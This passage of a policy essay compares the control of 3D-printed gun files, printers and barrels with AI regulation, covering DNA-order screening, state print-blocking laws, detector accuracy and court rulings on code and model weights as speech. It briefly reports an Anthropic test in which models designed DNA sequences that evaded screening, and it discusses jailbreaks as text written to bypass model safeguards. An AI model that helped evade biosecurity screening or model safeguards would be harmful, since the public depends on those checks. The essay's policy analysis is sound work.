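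If files are hard to control, governments could concentrate on the physical things people need to use them, which is an old method. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, and point out that knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, because the builder also needs the material.

For printed guns, the obvious things to control are barrels and ammunition, because most of the reliable designs used in the United States need a metal barrel and every gun needs ammunition. Federal law bars people who may not have guns, such as convicted felons, from having ammunition, but it doesn't require a background check for buying ammunition or barrels.

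Some states also restrict sales of ammunition and gun barrels. New York began background checks on ammunition buyers in September 2023. California's Senate Bill 704, signed in October 2025, requires most sales of separate gun barrels to take place in person through a licensed dealer. From July 2027, the dealer will also have to check whether the buyer may legally have a gun.

A rule on barrels has some clear advantages over a ban on files. Barrels cost money to make, must be shipped or sold in person, and have few uses outside guns. Their sellers are also easier to find than people who share files. ATF's rule on gun kits had a real effect on a similar market.

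But some customers apparently turned from kits to printers, and a barrel rule could cause a similar shift. Strict control of barrels doesn't make home production impossible, since the FGC-9 needs no commercial gun parts. It may still make home production slower and less attractive, especially for someone with little skill. The European cases also involve far fewer guns than the American trade in kits.

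Ammunition may be a better chokepoint because it is harder to replace. But rationing it would burden sport shooters long before it hindered a murderer, since lawful gun owners buy it in large quantities and a murderer may need only a few rounds. Background checks are more promising because they depend on who the buyer is, but they can't stop someone who has a clean record or a friend who will share. They also don't affect ammunition that people already have at home.

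### Ball's case for physical controls in biology

Dean Ball applies this argument to AI in *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He considers software a form of knowledge and thinks governments will always struggle to stop its spread. Serious enforcement against dangerous biological models would mean removing open models, scientific data and common programming tools from the internet, which he doubts is possible without something like China's national firewall.

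Ball also argues that rules based on computing power would miss useful biological models. His example is CodonBERT, a model for designing the genetic sequences used in mRNA medicines. Its developers trained it on four Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $1,000 to rent. Sastry and colleagues agree that this is a weakness, citing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took far less computing power than GPT-4.

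Ball would instead control the equipment and services that turn a biological design into a real organism. He proposes export rules for machines that synthesise DNA and RNA, compulsory screening of orders for genetic material, and identity checks on the customers of data centres and "cloud labs", where researchers run automated experiments remotely. He also wants diplomats to persuade other countries to do the same, because buyers could otherwise order from abroad.

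Some of his evidence is out of date. He relied on a RAND study that found no significant difference between the attack plans people made with and without the language models of the time. By spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was close to being able to help novices cause severe biological harm.

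Better models don't necessarily weaken Ball's case, however, because restricting access to materials matters more when more people can get good advice about a pathogen. Laboratory work also seems to have remained an obstacle. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt biology tasks using either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. Only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the models made no significant difference. That result may not hold for newer models or for people with some training. The biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were mostly more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

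### Who checks DNA orders

Screening compares an order with a database of dangerous sequences. If the order matches one, the supplier can ask who the customer is and what the material is for. The seven features favour this kind of rule because the order passes through a company and the harmful use is at least partly visible in advance.

The United States nonetheless had no general legal requirement for screening in February 2026. President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen, starting in April 2025. President Trump rescinded that order and issued another that would have extended screening to research without federal money. The deadline for a new framework passed without one. Transformer reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The researcher Steph Batalis told the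 magazine that without such a law, an attacker might not need to evade the checks.

A legal requirement would still leave gaps. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* warns that better screening software can't make up for suppliers who don't take part, or for countries that apply the rules unevenly. Screening against a database of known dangers may also miss new ones. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* describes how cheaper synthesis, automation and computer-aided design have spread abilities that only elite facilities once had, and have created ways around controls based on lists of known agents.

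In one safety test that Anthropic ran, its models could design DNA sequences that worked or sequences that got past screening, but no model could reliably design sequences that did both. This is mildly encouraging about screening in early 2026, but the next model might do both, so anyone who relies on screening will need to keep testing it.

The delay in Washington shows that enforceability isn't the only problem with AI restrictions. Screening is the physical control that both Ball, a critic of AI regulation, and many biosecurity experts support. The technology for it already existed, but more than two years after Biden's order, Congress had still not required it.

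### Cyberattacks need few special materials

Ball's argument is about biological and chemical weapons, and it is much weaker for cyberattacks. After an AI model designs a pathogen, someone must still make it in a laboratory, but working attack code written by a model is already most of the weapon, and the only other equipment needed is a computer with an internet connection.

Harris explains that cyber weapons generally require no special materials or facilities. She concludes that this lack of chokepoints makes their development nearly impossible to govern. Countries have mostly regulated harmful acts instead. When she wrote, 47 countries had joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which commits them to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers.

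This matters for the argument from printed guns because the government's strongest action against an AI product so far, the June 2026 order against Anthropic, concerned finding and exploiting software flaws. Controls on DNA would not prevent that kind of misuse, but governments can still punish attackers, help defenders repair their software, or rely on providers of hosted models to refuse and report dangerous requests.

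Chips are the one physical input that might help. Harris makes an exception for high-end cyber operations, which are difficult and expensive, and an attacker who wanted to run thousands of copies of a large model would need a lot of hardware. If the attacker rented it, the identity checks discussed by both Ball and Sastry and colleagues could let the cloud company notice. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. Smaller models can run on a laptop. An attacker who needs only one copy of an open-weight model may not need to buy or rent enough hardware to attract attention.

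## Making a general-purpose machine refuse one use

Lawmakers who can't control gun files could try to control the printers instead, but an outsider can rarely tell what a printer is making. Print blocking is meant to solve this by having the printer itself check every design and refuse the ones for guns. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could make print blocking compulsory on new machines. Washington State considered the same idea but instead passed a law against people who print guns. Neither print-blocking mandate has taken effect, and possibly neither will.

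### New York's sales ban

New York's governor signed the law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026). A printer has blocking technology if it will not start a job until an algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, any "major component of a firearm", and devices that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law also counts machines that cut material away as printers, so it covers computer-controlled mills such as the Ghost Gunner.

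The sales ban in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) depends on a series of deadlines. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, the state must convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, artificial intelligence and firearms regulation. The group then has a year to recommend standards, and the state has nine more months to issue rules. The ban starts one year after the rules are issued. Counting from the signing, it would start around May 2029 if every step took the full time allowed. But if the working group reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue rules until the group decides otherwise, and the ban can't start without them. The law doesn't specify how accurate a detector must be to count as feasible, so the experts will have to decide that too.

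The ban covers anyone who sells or delivers a printer in the state. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that this includes people selling used machines. Owners may keep using the printers they have. The attorney general can go to court to stop illegal sales, anyone harmed by a violation can sue, and companies in the gun industry face a penalty of $5,000 per product. To buy a printer without blocking technology, a person needs a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, and must then get the attorney general's written approval.

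New York may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with companies developing detectors. The state must protect the library against leaks and misuse. Many of the files are presumably online already, but the scans could include unpublished designs.

### California waits for a standard

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the restriction on printer sales depend on ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for industry. Starting no later than 1 July 2027, the California Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations. One year later, it becomes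 illegal to sell a printer that doesn't comply.

If ASTM has published no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking for one. The ban could therefore begin as late as mid-2032, or never. In *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, Stevenson (2026) thinks ASTM is very unlikely to issue a standard, which would leave the law "effectively neutered". Stevenson runs a 3D-printing news site and dislikes the law, and he offers no evidence about ASTM's plans.

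The bill's June version was much stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), it required the state to write its own standards by September 2028, including acceptable rates for missed guns and false alarms. Selling non-compliant printers would have become illegal in December 2029, with civil penalties of up to $25,000. Disabling the filter to make guns would have been a misdemeanour. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators removed all this over the summer. The final act makes non-compliant sales unlawful but sets no penalty of its own.

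California's act regulates sales and paid transfers of 3D printers, so people can keep using an old printer, but the final text doesn't exempt them if they sell it. *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) is therefore only partly right that existing machines will be exempt. The June version exempted private sales of older printers. The only exemption written into the final act is for printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the state can add others.

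### Washington punishes the maker

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2320 on 24 March 2026 (Washington Governor's Office, 2026). *An Act Relating to the regulation of firearm manufacturing* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) covers gun-making with 3D printers, computer-controlled mills or "digital firearm manufacturing code". The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, which opposed the bill, describes it as a ban on the private use of these machines to make guns and parts that state law already prohibits or restricts, and on the private possession of gun files (NRA-ILA, 2026). Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* describes the law as centring on the maker's intent.

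The same legislators also proposed print blocking in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), but that bill died in committee. It would have required features that even a skilled user could not defeat, a standard few consumer devices could meet. California's June version, by contrast, forbade the state to require that the technology catch every gun or stop every attempt at evasion.

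House Bill 2320 doesn't require any change to the printers, so it avoids the technical problems of the other two laws. But police still have to find out who is printing guns at home.

### Two ways to recognise a gun part

The simpler way to detect a gun file is to compare it with a list of known ones. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents and check whether it matches the hash of a known gun file. This takes little computing power and almost never confuses two different files. But Weinberg, who worked on detecting gun parts while overseeing trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, calls it fragile. Even a small change to a design alters its hash, including changes that don't affect how the part works. The printer also needs a regular internet connection to keep its list up to date.

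The alternative is software that measures the geometry and dimensions of a design and rejects anything that closely resembles a gun part. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph, according to an Associated Press story on the ABC News site. This method can catch altered copies, but it can also flag harmless objects that look similar. It also needs more computing power. According to Weinberg, desktop printers don't have enough, so they would need better chips or have to send each design to a remote computer.

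Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops such software, told the Associated Press that geometric search "is mature, it's deployed" and ready for this job. Weinberg wrote earlier in 2026 that software able to tell a gun part from a hinge did not exist. They may be talking about different tasks, since software can be good at finding parts that resemble a known gun part and still be unable to identify what an unfamiliar part is for.

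A part's shape often doesn't reveal its function. Weinberg points out that a spring might belong in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult, and that the switch for a gun's safety looks much like the switch for a door. Function also depends on the part's material, the other parts around it and the owner's plans, and the design file may contain none of this. Different shapes can also do the same job, so a new gun part may not resemble anything in the library.

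A complete pistol frame should be easier to recognise than a spring, because few other objects have the same features in the same places. A rule limited to frames and receivers would probably cause fewer mistakes than New York's rule, which covers every major component. Conversion devices are among the most dangerous things people print, but they are harder to recognise because they are small and simple. Rory Mir of EFF told the Associated Press that an S-shaped wall hanger might look like one.

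New York's rule also covers unfinished frames and receivers, so its detectors will need a clear way to distinguish an unfinished receiver from an ordinary piece of plastic.

### What the experiments found

Two published experiments give some idea of how well detectors work, though neither tested a commercial print blocker. In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) started with 22 designs, including pistols, revolvers, toy guns, a cup and a horse. They converted the printing instructions into pictures of each object from three sides, and rotated the objects to produce 62,200 pictures. They trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 51,840 of these and tested it on the rest.

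The network sorted each picture into one of ten categories and was right 93.6 per cent of the time with all three views and 92.1 per cent with only one. Another test simulated a printer that has no access to the file and has to recognise the object through cameras as it takes shape. Accuracy fell to 78.4 per cent at best. The network needed about 70 pictures to classify the object, out of an average of roughly 100 per object, so a real printer would already have made much of the gun.

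These results probably overstate how well the system would work in practice. The researchers drew the training and test pictures at random from the same 22 designs, so the network mostly had to recognise a familiar object from a new angle. A print blocker would also have to recognise guns that were not in its training data. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Its accuracy figure counts confusing a pistol with a revolver the same as confusing a pistol with a cup, but only the second mistake would make a print blocker fail. Li and colleagues write that building a robust system "remains a tough task".

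In the more recent experiment, *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that turn a picture into a printable shape. They started with 114 pictures of objects such as gun receivers, knuckledusters, lock-opening tools and toy guns, and added altered versions to make a set of 1,057. The systems reproduced many of the dangerous shapes well, and the commercial services flagged only three requests.

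Liu and colleagues then tried three safeguards: screening the picture, retraining the AI system to avoid harmful shapes, and screening the finished shape. Screening the finished shape, the safeguard closest to print blocking, scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a measure where 1 means catching every harmful shape with no false alarms. But both it and the retraining had false-alarm rates above 30 per cent on harmless objects that closely resembled harmful ones. All the safeguards combined let through less than 1 per cent of the harmful shapes, but their overall false-alarm rate was 11 per cent.

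That 11 per cent is probably too high for a home printer. The researchers tested for many kinds of dangerous object and deliberately included confusing look-alikes, whereas most people print things like vases, brackets and figurines. The rate for everyday printing could be far lower, but neither experiment measured it. The Associated Press story gives no error rate for Physna's software.

### Ten gun parts in a million prints

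When gun parts are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can stop far more harmless prints than gun parts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten out of a million print jobs are for gun parts, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of those jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will stop nine or ten gun parts and about 10,000 harmless prints, so only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real.

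The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate if the detector still catches 95 per cent of gun parts.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million jobs | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | About 110,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 11,600 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9 or 10 | About half |

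Nobody knows how many print jobs are for guns. David Carpenter, the parts seller who spoke to Reason, says he gets thousands of orders a month for metal parts that go into printed pistols. If the world's 3 million or so printers each ran ten jobs a month, 3,000 pistol frames would be 100 in every million jobs, ten times as many as in the example. A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still stop about a hundred harmless prints for every gun part. This estimate is very rough because the ten jobs a month are a guess and Carpenter has a reason to exaggerate.

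The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. New York's two sections and California's act require the printer to refuse the job, but don't require anyone to tell the police. Wrongly blocking a shelf bracket is therefore only a nuisance, though 10,000 mistaken police reports would be a serious problem. Still, frequent nuisances would give honest users a reason to look for software without the filter, and the more of them use it, the easier it becomes for everyone else to find. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable caused a similar problem by wrongly refusing coding requests.

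A detector that looked only for exact or very close copies of popular gun files would cause far fewer false alarms. It would miss new designs and heavily altered ones, but it might still stop a beginner who downloads a well-known file and prints it.

### Why copiers can refuse banknotes

Many colour copiers already block the copying of banknotes. Notes in many currencies carry a pattern of small rings, the EURion constellation, which copiers can detect. Central banks have also developed detection software that some makers of image programs, including Adobe, have built into their products.

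Recognising banknotes is much easier than recognising guns. Central banks issue a limited number of notes and usually keep each design for years. Gun designers publish new files all the time, and Schaufelbühl and colleagues had found more than 1,000 designs by 2023. A central bank can also print a mark on its notes purely to help machines detect them. Such a mark is unlikely to appear by chance on a birthday card, so a copier can look for it and raise few false alarms, even though hardly any of what people copy is money. Designers of printable guns have no reason to add a mark like that.

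Forgers also need their copies to look like real money, so if they change a note's appearance enough to get it past a copier, they risk making it less convincing to a shopkeeper. A gun part, by contrast, only has to work. EFF contrasts the "very specific and static design" of currency with a ban based on what an object does, which would need an ever-growing list.

Weinberg's argument rests mainly on who controls the machines. A fairly small number of companies make paper printers, and they actively discourage customers from modifying them. Most 3D printers, however, run on open-source software, so a single update could remove the filter. He expects some popular programs to leave the filter out by default, so people might bypass it without meaning to. He admits he is no expert on how well the banknote system works.

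This part of his case may weaken if 3D-printer companies take more control of their machines. EFF reports that Bambu Lab, a printer manufacturer, issued software updates that made it harder to use OrcaSlicer, an open-source slicer, and made some concessions after customers objected. If a few companies came to dominate the market with locked machines, the industry would look more like the paper-printer industry. But gun designs would still be numerous and unmarked, so they would remain harder to detect than banknotes.

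### Deterrence, privacy and locked printers

Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, thinks blocking is worthwhile because existing laws are hard to enforce in people's homes. By its count, eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them. The bill's author cited an Everytown finding that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024, though the committee's analysis doesn't give the number recovered in 2020.

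*Leading the Way* (2026), a press release from Moms Demand Action, a group allied with Everytown, lists recent cases from California. In San Jose, investigators found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom. In San Diego, a 16-year-old was accused of supplying guns. A campaign group chose these examples, but they suggest that some of the people printing guns are young amateurs rather than professional traffickers. A filter might well have deterred a teenager at the start, but it would be less likely to stop someone determined enough to make 27 guns.

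Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, writes that supporters are betting the extra trouble will discourage most would-be makers. The Association of 3D Printing supports the New York and California legislation, even though its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work" and called it mainly a political statement. He expects criminals to change their designs or print elsewhere.

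The opposition in California was unusually broad. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) lists as opponents the NRA, the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch, the repair company iFixit, the Free Software Foundation, printer sellers such as MatterHackers and several aerospace companies. One reason for businesses to object is that a company's unreleased products or an artist's unpublished work could leak if a printer has to send designs to a remote computer for checking. Fabbaloo adds that some manufacturers are legally required to work offline because their designs are sensitive.

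EFF also fears that the list of forbidden shapes will grow. It imagines Nintendo blocking a homemade Pikachu toy, or the tractor maker John Deere blocking a replacement part. New York's final text limits the required detector and the state library to firearms and firearm parts, so a wider mandate would probably need another law. But a manufacturer that had installed the software could use it for its own purposes.

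In a separate article about California, EFF argued that the misdemeanour in AB 2047 would effectively criminalise open-source printer software. That seems overstated, at least for the June version, which applied only to people who disabled the filter intending to make guns or sold modified printers intending to help others do so. EFF's worry about competition is more convincing. Small companies would have more trouble than large ones paying for detection software and government approval, and printer makers could use the law as an excuse to lock customers into their own products.

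That risk is hard to separate from the filter's effectiveness. The June version let manufacturers either build the detector into the printer's firmware, the basic software that runs the machine, or make the printer accept jobs only from approved slicing software. It also allowed designs compatible with open-source software, but only if they were just as hard to defeat. The more freedom owners have to change their printers, the more easily they can remove the filter. Taking that freedom away would make blocking more effective, but it would restrict millions of people who have never tried to print a gun.

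Even a well-locked filter would reach only new machines, since neither state's mandate would require the owners of older ones to add it.

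## Gun files, model weights and free speech

While print blocking targets printers, New Jersey has targeted people who share gun files. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to give such a file to an unlicensed person there. It can evidently enforce this against at least one publisher, Defense Distributed. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the appeals court ruling on the law, Krause (2026) recounts that the company complied with a warning letter from the state in July 2018. Since it resumed posting files in 2020, it has screened its customers and turned away New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. The law could still fail in court, because the company argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its files much as it protects books.

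### How a workable ban can lose in court

Courts are hardest on laws that restrict speech because of what it tells people. Under "strict scrutiny", the government must show a compelling reason for such a law and tailor the law narrowly to it. If a law has another aim and restricts speech only as a side effect, courts usually apply the milder "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important aim and no more restriction than the aim needs. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Even if a government could easily stop one publisher from printing a manual, it might then lose the lawsuit.

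This risk may have helped to end the federal case against Defense Distributed. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a State Department spokesman said after the 2018 settlement that the Justice Department had recommended it because the government would probably have lost on free-speech grounds. The spokesman was defending an unpopular decision, but the explanation is plausible. The government had won in the Fifth Circuit, but only on whether the files could go online during the lawsuit. The majority reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were out, whereas a delay would harm the company's rights only temporarily. The dissent objected that officials could refuse permission to publish with almost no review by a judge. If the spokesman was right, the government gave up partly because of a legal weakness unrelated to how easily files can be copied.

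### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Around 2000, three appeals courts considered whether computer code is speech. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other software converts it into object code for the computer.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who had challenged the encryption export rules. The majority held that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, since they wrote it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The dissenting judge thought it was a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. Krause's account shows that the court expressed no opinion on whether object code was protected, although Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that it denied protection. The court later withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing.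 *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, though lawyers and judges often cite it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks it established only that being code does not prevent something from being speech.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. The court considered what the code could do relevant only to whether the government had a good enough reason to regulate it. It called for intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

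The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that by this reasoning everything is expressive. Handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank is an effective way to show how it is done, but neither act is speech for that reason. Rozenshtein and Krause both rely on Kerr's argument.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The defendant had posted its source code and object code. The Second Circuit reasoned that whether code is speech depends on whom the programmer is addressing. Code that informs another programmer is speech, even if it is object code. A command to a computer is never speech, and a message to an ordinary user may or may not be. But the court upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted its ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it gave to readers.

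*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on AI release policy, claims that courts have consistently protected code and that a prior restraint on publishing it faces strict scrutiny. This is too confident, because both *Junger* and *Corley* called for intermediate scrutiny, a milder test.

### The New Jersey ruling

New Jersey's law covers design files and other code that stores an object as a digital model, if a 3D printer could use them to make a gun, receiver, magazine or other gun component. The current text, reproduced in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), counts posting, sharing and advertising as distribution, even if no one pays. The law also bans unlicensed people from printing guns. According to the lawyers, New Jersey's attorney general mentioned Cody Wilson by name at the signing ceremony and warned, "we will come after you."

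Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued in Texas in 2018, and the two sides spent years fighting over which state's federal court should hear the case. A court in New Jersey dismissed it in 2023. The judge offered the plaintiffs a chance to add facts about the files, but they declined. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously upheld the dismissal.

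Judge Krause distinguished between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all, and protection, which is whether it defeats the law in question. She held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts can't assume it does, because code is inherently functional. She rejected the comparison with a musical score, since playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. A rule that all code is speech would also cast doubt on laws against spreading computer viruses. To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a court should now consider:

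- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The complaint failed partly because it didn't show which files the law restricted. It listed file formats and mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator without explaining what was in them. Some of the files, such as text notes on federal gun laws, were plainly outside the ban. The plaintiffs also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but gave too few facts about what the files conveyed or how people used them.

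They had argued more broadly that the files were information and that sharing information is speech. Krause answered that aeronautical charts are also full of information, but courts have treated them as technical tools, closer to a compass than to a book. She also rejected the claim that the law was too vague, because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact that a jury can decide.

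### What the court left open

The Third Circuit didn't decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are. Krause noted that design files may not fit neatly into either source code or object code. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from the gun-control group's lawyers, claims that the ruling confirms states' power to restrict the files, as California, Delaware and Washington also do. That overstates the ruling, which rejected an inadequate complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), by contrast, judges that technology companies now have a better chance of protection for expressive code.

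Wilson told Courthouse News that the judges' ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". His criticism would be more convincing if the plaintiffs hadn't turned down the chance to add facts. A better complaint might describe designers who study one another's files, report faults and publish improved versions. That looks a lot like the communication between programmers that the Second Circuit recognised in *Corley*. But New Jersey could then make the argument that won *Corley*, that it restricts the files because of what they make a printer do, so a gun designer might well establish that the First Amendment covers the files and still lose.

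Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, No. 26-184. Blackman and Flores argue that *Junger* was right that a court should first accept communicative code as speech and then ask whether its function justifies a restriction. They point out that courts treat threats and incitement this way. The order matters because under the Third Circuit's approach a publisher must show expressive use before the government has to justify anything. The lawyers also say that in another case, a federal court in Florida adopted the five-part test within weeks and refused temporary relief.

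New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Supreme Court asked it to on 24 September. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of 2 December, the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case. The petitioners also ask whether the case should have gone back to Texas, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code. The complaint contains few facts about the files, which may count against the petitioners.

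### A printer that can read a book

In *Free Speech and Computer Code*, a 2018 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh uses three comparisons to explain why gun files are hard to classify.

He begins with a physical gadget that makes a 3D printer produce gun parts when someone plugs it in. The government could ban the gadget without violating the First Amendment. Engineers could learn a lot by taking it apart, but the ban would target what the gadget does. A gun file has the same effect on the printer, so it is hard to see why software should get more protection than hardware.

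Volokh then compares the file to *Gunsmithing at Home*, an illustrated manual. A ban on the book would face very demanding scrutiny and would probably be unconstitutional, even in a place where making guns at home was illegal. He thinks the law can distinguish giving people information from giving them a mechanism. For example, the government can restrict chemicals used in bombs much more easily than it can restrict chemistry textbooks. But a gun file does both, since it informs a designer and also runs a machine.

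Finally, he imagines a printer that can follow instructions written in English. Its owner gives it a link to *Gunsmithing at Home*, tells it which pages to follow, and gets a gun. The book is now a gun file too, so if the government may ban gun files for what they make a printer do, it could apparently ban the book as well. If it can't, perhaps it can't ban today's files either.

Rules aimed at function must usually leave people other good ways to communicate the same ideas, and Volokh suggests that this requirement might distinguish a ban on gun files from a ban on books. A ban on today's gun files meets the requirement because anyone can still explain gunmaking in ordinary English. A ban on everything the imagined printer could read would be unconstitutional because it would leave no such alternative. Volokh worries, however, that this distinction may be too fine to protect books.

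A ban on gun files is easier to defend in court if manuals remain legal, but the ban achieves less as machines get better at using manuals. Volokh thought the printer he imagined might be a few decades away. Language models can already turn a request in plain English into a working program, and the image-to-3D systems that Liu and colleagues tested turned pictures of dangerous objects into printable shapes. As these tools improve, whether a text counts as a description or a machine instruction will depend less on the text and more on what someone does with it.

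The Third Circuit's test partly addresses this problem. A manual sold to a reader is communication between people, but the same pages may be only a command when given to a machine. Someone who posts a text online, however, can't know whether others will read it or give it to a machine. A jailbreak for an AI model, for example, may be a paragraph of ordinary English whose main purpose is to bypass the model's safeguards, yet security researchers publish jailbreaks to inform one another. Punishing everyone who posts one would restrict that discussion, whereas requiring AI providers to block jailbreaks would still let people publish them.

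Volokh's comparisons therefore suggest regulating the machine that acts on the text. For AI, however, much of that machine consists of weights, which are also a file.

### Whether model weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general First Amendment right to publish weights. People use source code to explain ideas to one another, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose main use is to make a computer produce outputs. Even a skilled engineer can't learn what they mean by reading them. He allows for exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, although most users rely on hosted models and don't need the file. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

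In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes weights either, since an automated training process produces them. They were defending SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, which they said would restrict weights because of dangerous abilities, not any message. They accept that a law banning AI systems from criticising the government would be unconstitutional. In *Securing the Weights* (2026), Trevino and Nikolich also regard sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

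Paradis (2024) gives the best reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He says that people on both sides of the debate tend to conflate a model's algorithms, which are instructions, with its weights, which are data. A language model's weights encode patterns from a huge collection of human speech chosen by its developers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do it. Paradis thinks choosing what a model learns should be treated the same way. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

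Paradis also argues that speech need not be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the marks on a compact disc or the numbers in an image file, but the First Amendment still protects the song and the picture. This is a good answer to the claim that unreadable numbers can't be speech. But a disc plays back a song that someone recorded, whereas a model produces new text that its developer never saw, which weakens the comparison. Paradis acknowledges that models transform their source material far more than a disc does, but he sees nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive.

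Paradis's argument is strongest against a law that tries to control a model's opinions. He points to China, where officials check that models express approved ideas. The argument is less persuasive against a law restricting a model's ability to find software flaws, since the government would object to that ability whatever opinions the model expressed. Paradis would allow laws against particular dangerous uses and notes that security laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny.

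The 2026 ruling mostly supports Rozenshtein's side. Weights are made for a computer to run, and under the Third Circuit's test the publisher has to show that they do something more. The aeronautical charts example also weakens any argument that weights deserve protection simply because they are data. But Krause excluded only purely functional code, with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent". A laboratory that publishes weights so that other researchers can study the model could point to a real exchange of ideas. That might be enough for First Amendment coverage, and the government would then have to justify its restriction, probably under intermediate scrutiny. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, where many leading AI companies are based.

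Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a system that requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, provided that it has proper procedural safeguards. They think a rule classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. A finished model is therefore easier to restrict than a paper explaining how to build one, though a well-funded rival might learn a lot from the paper.

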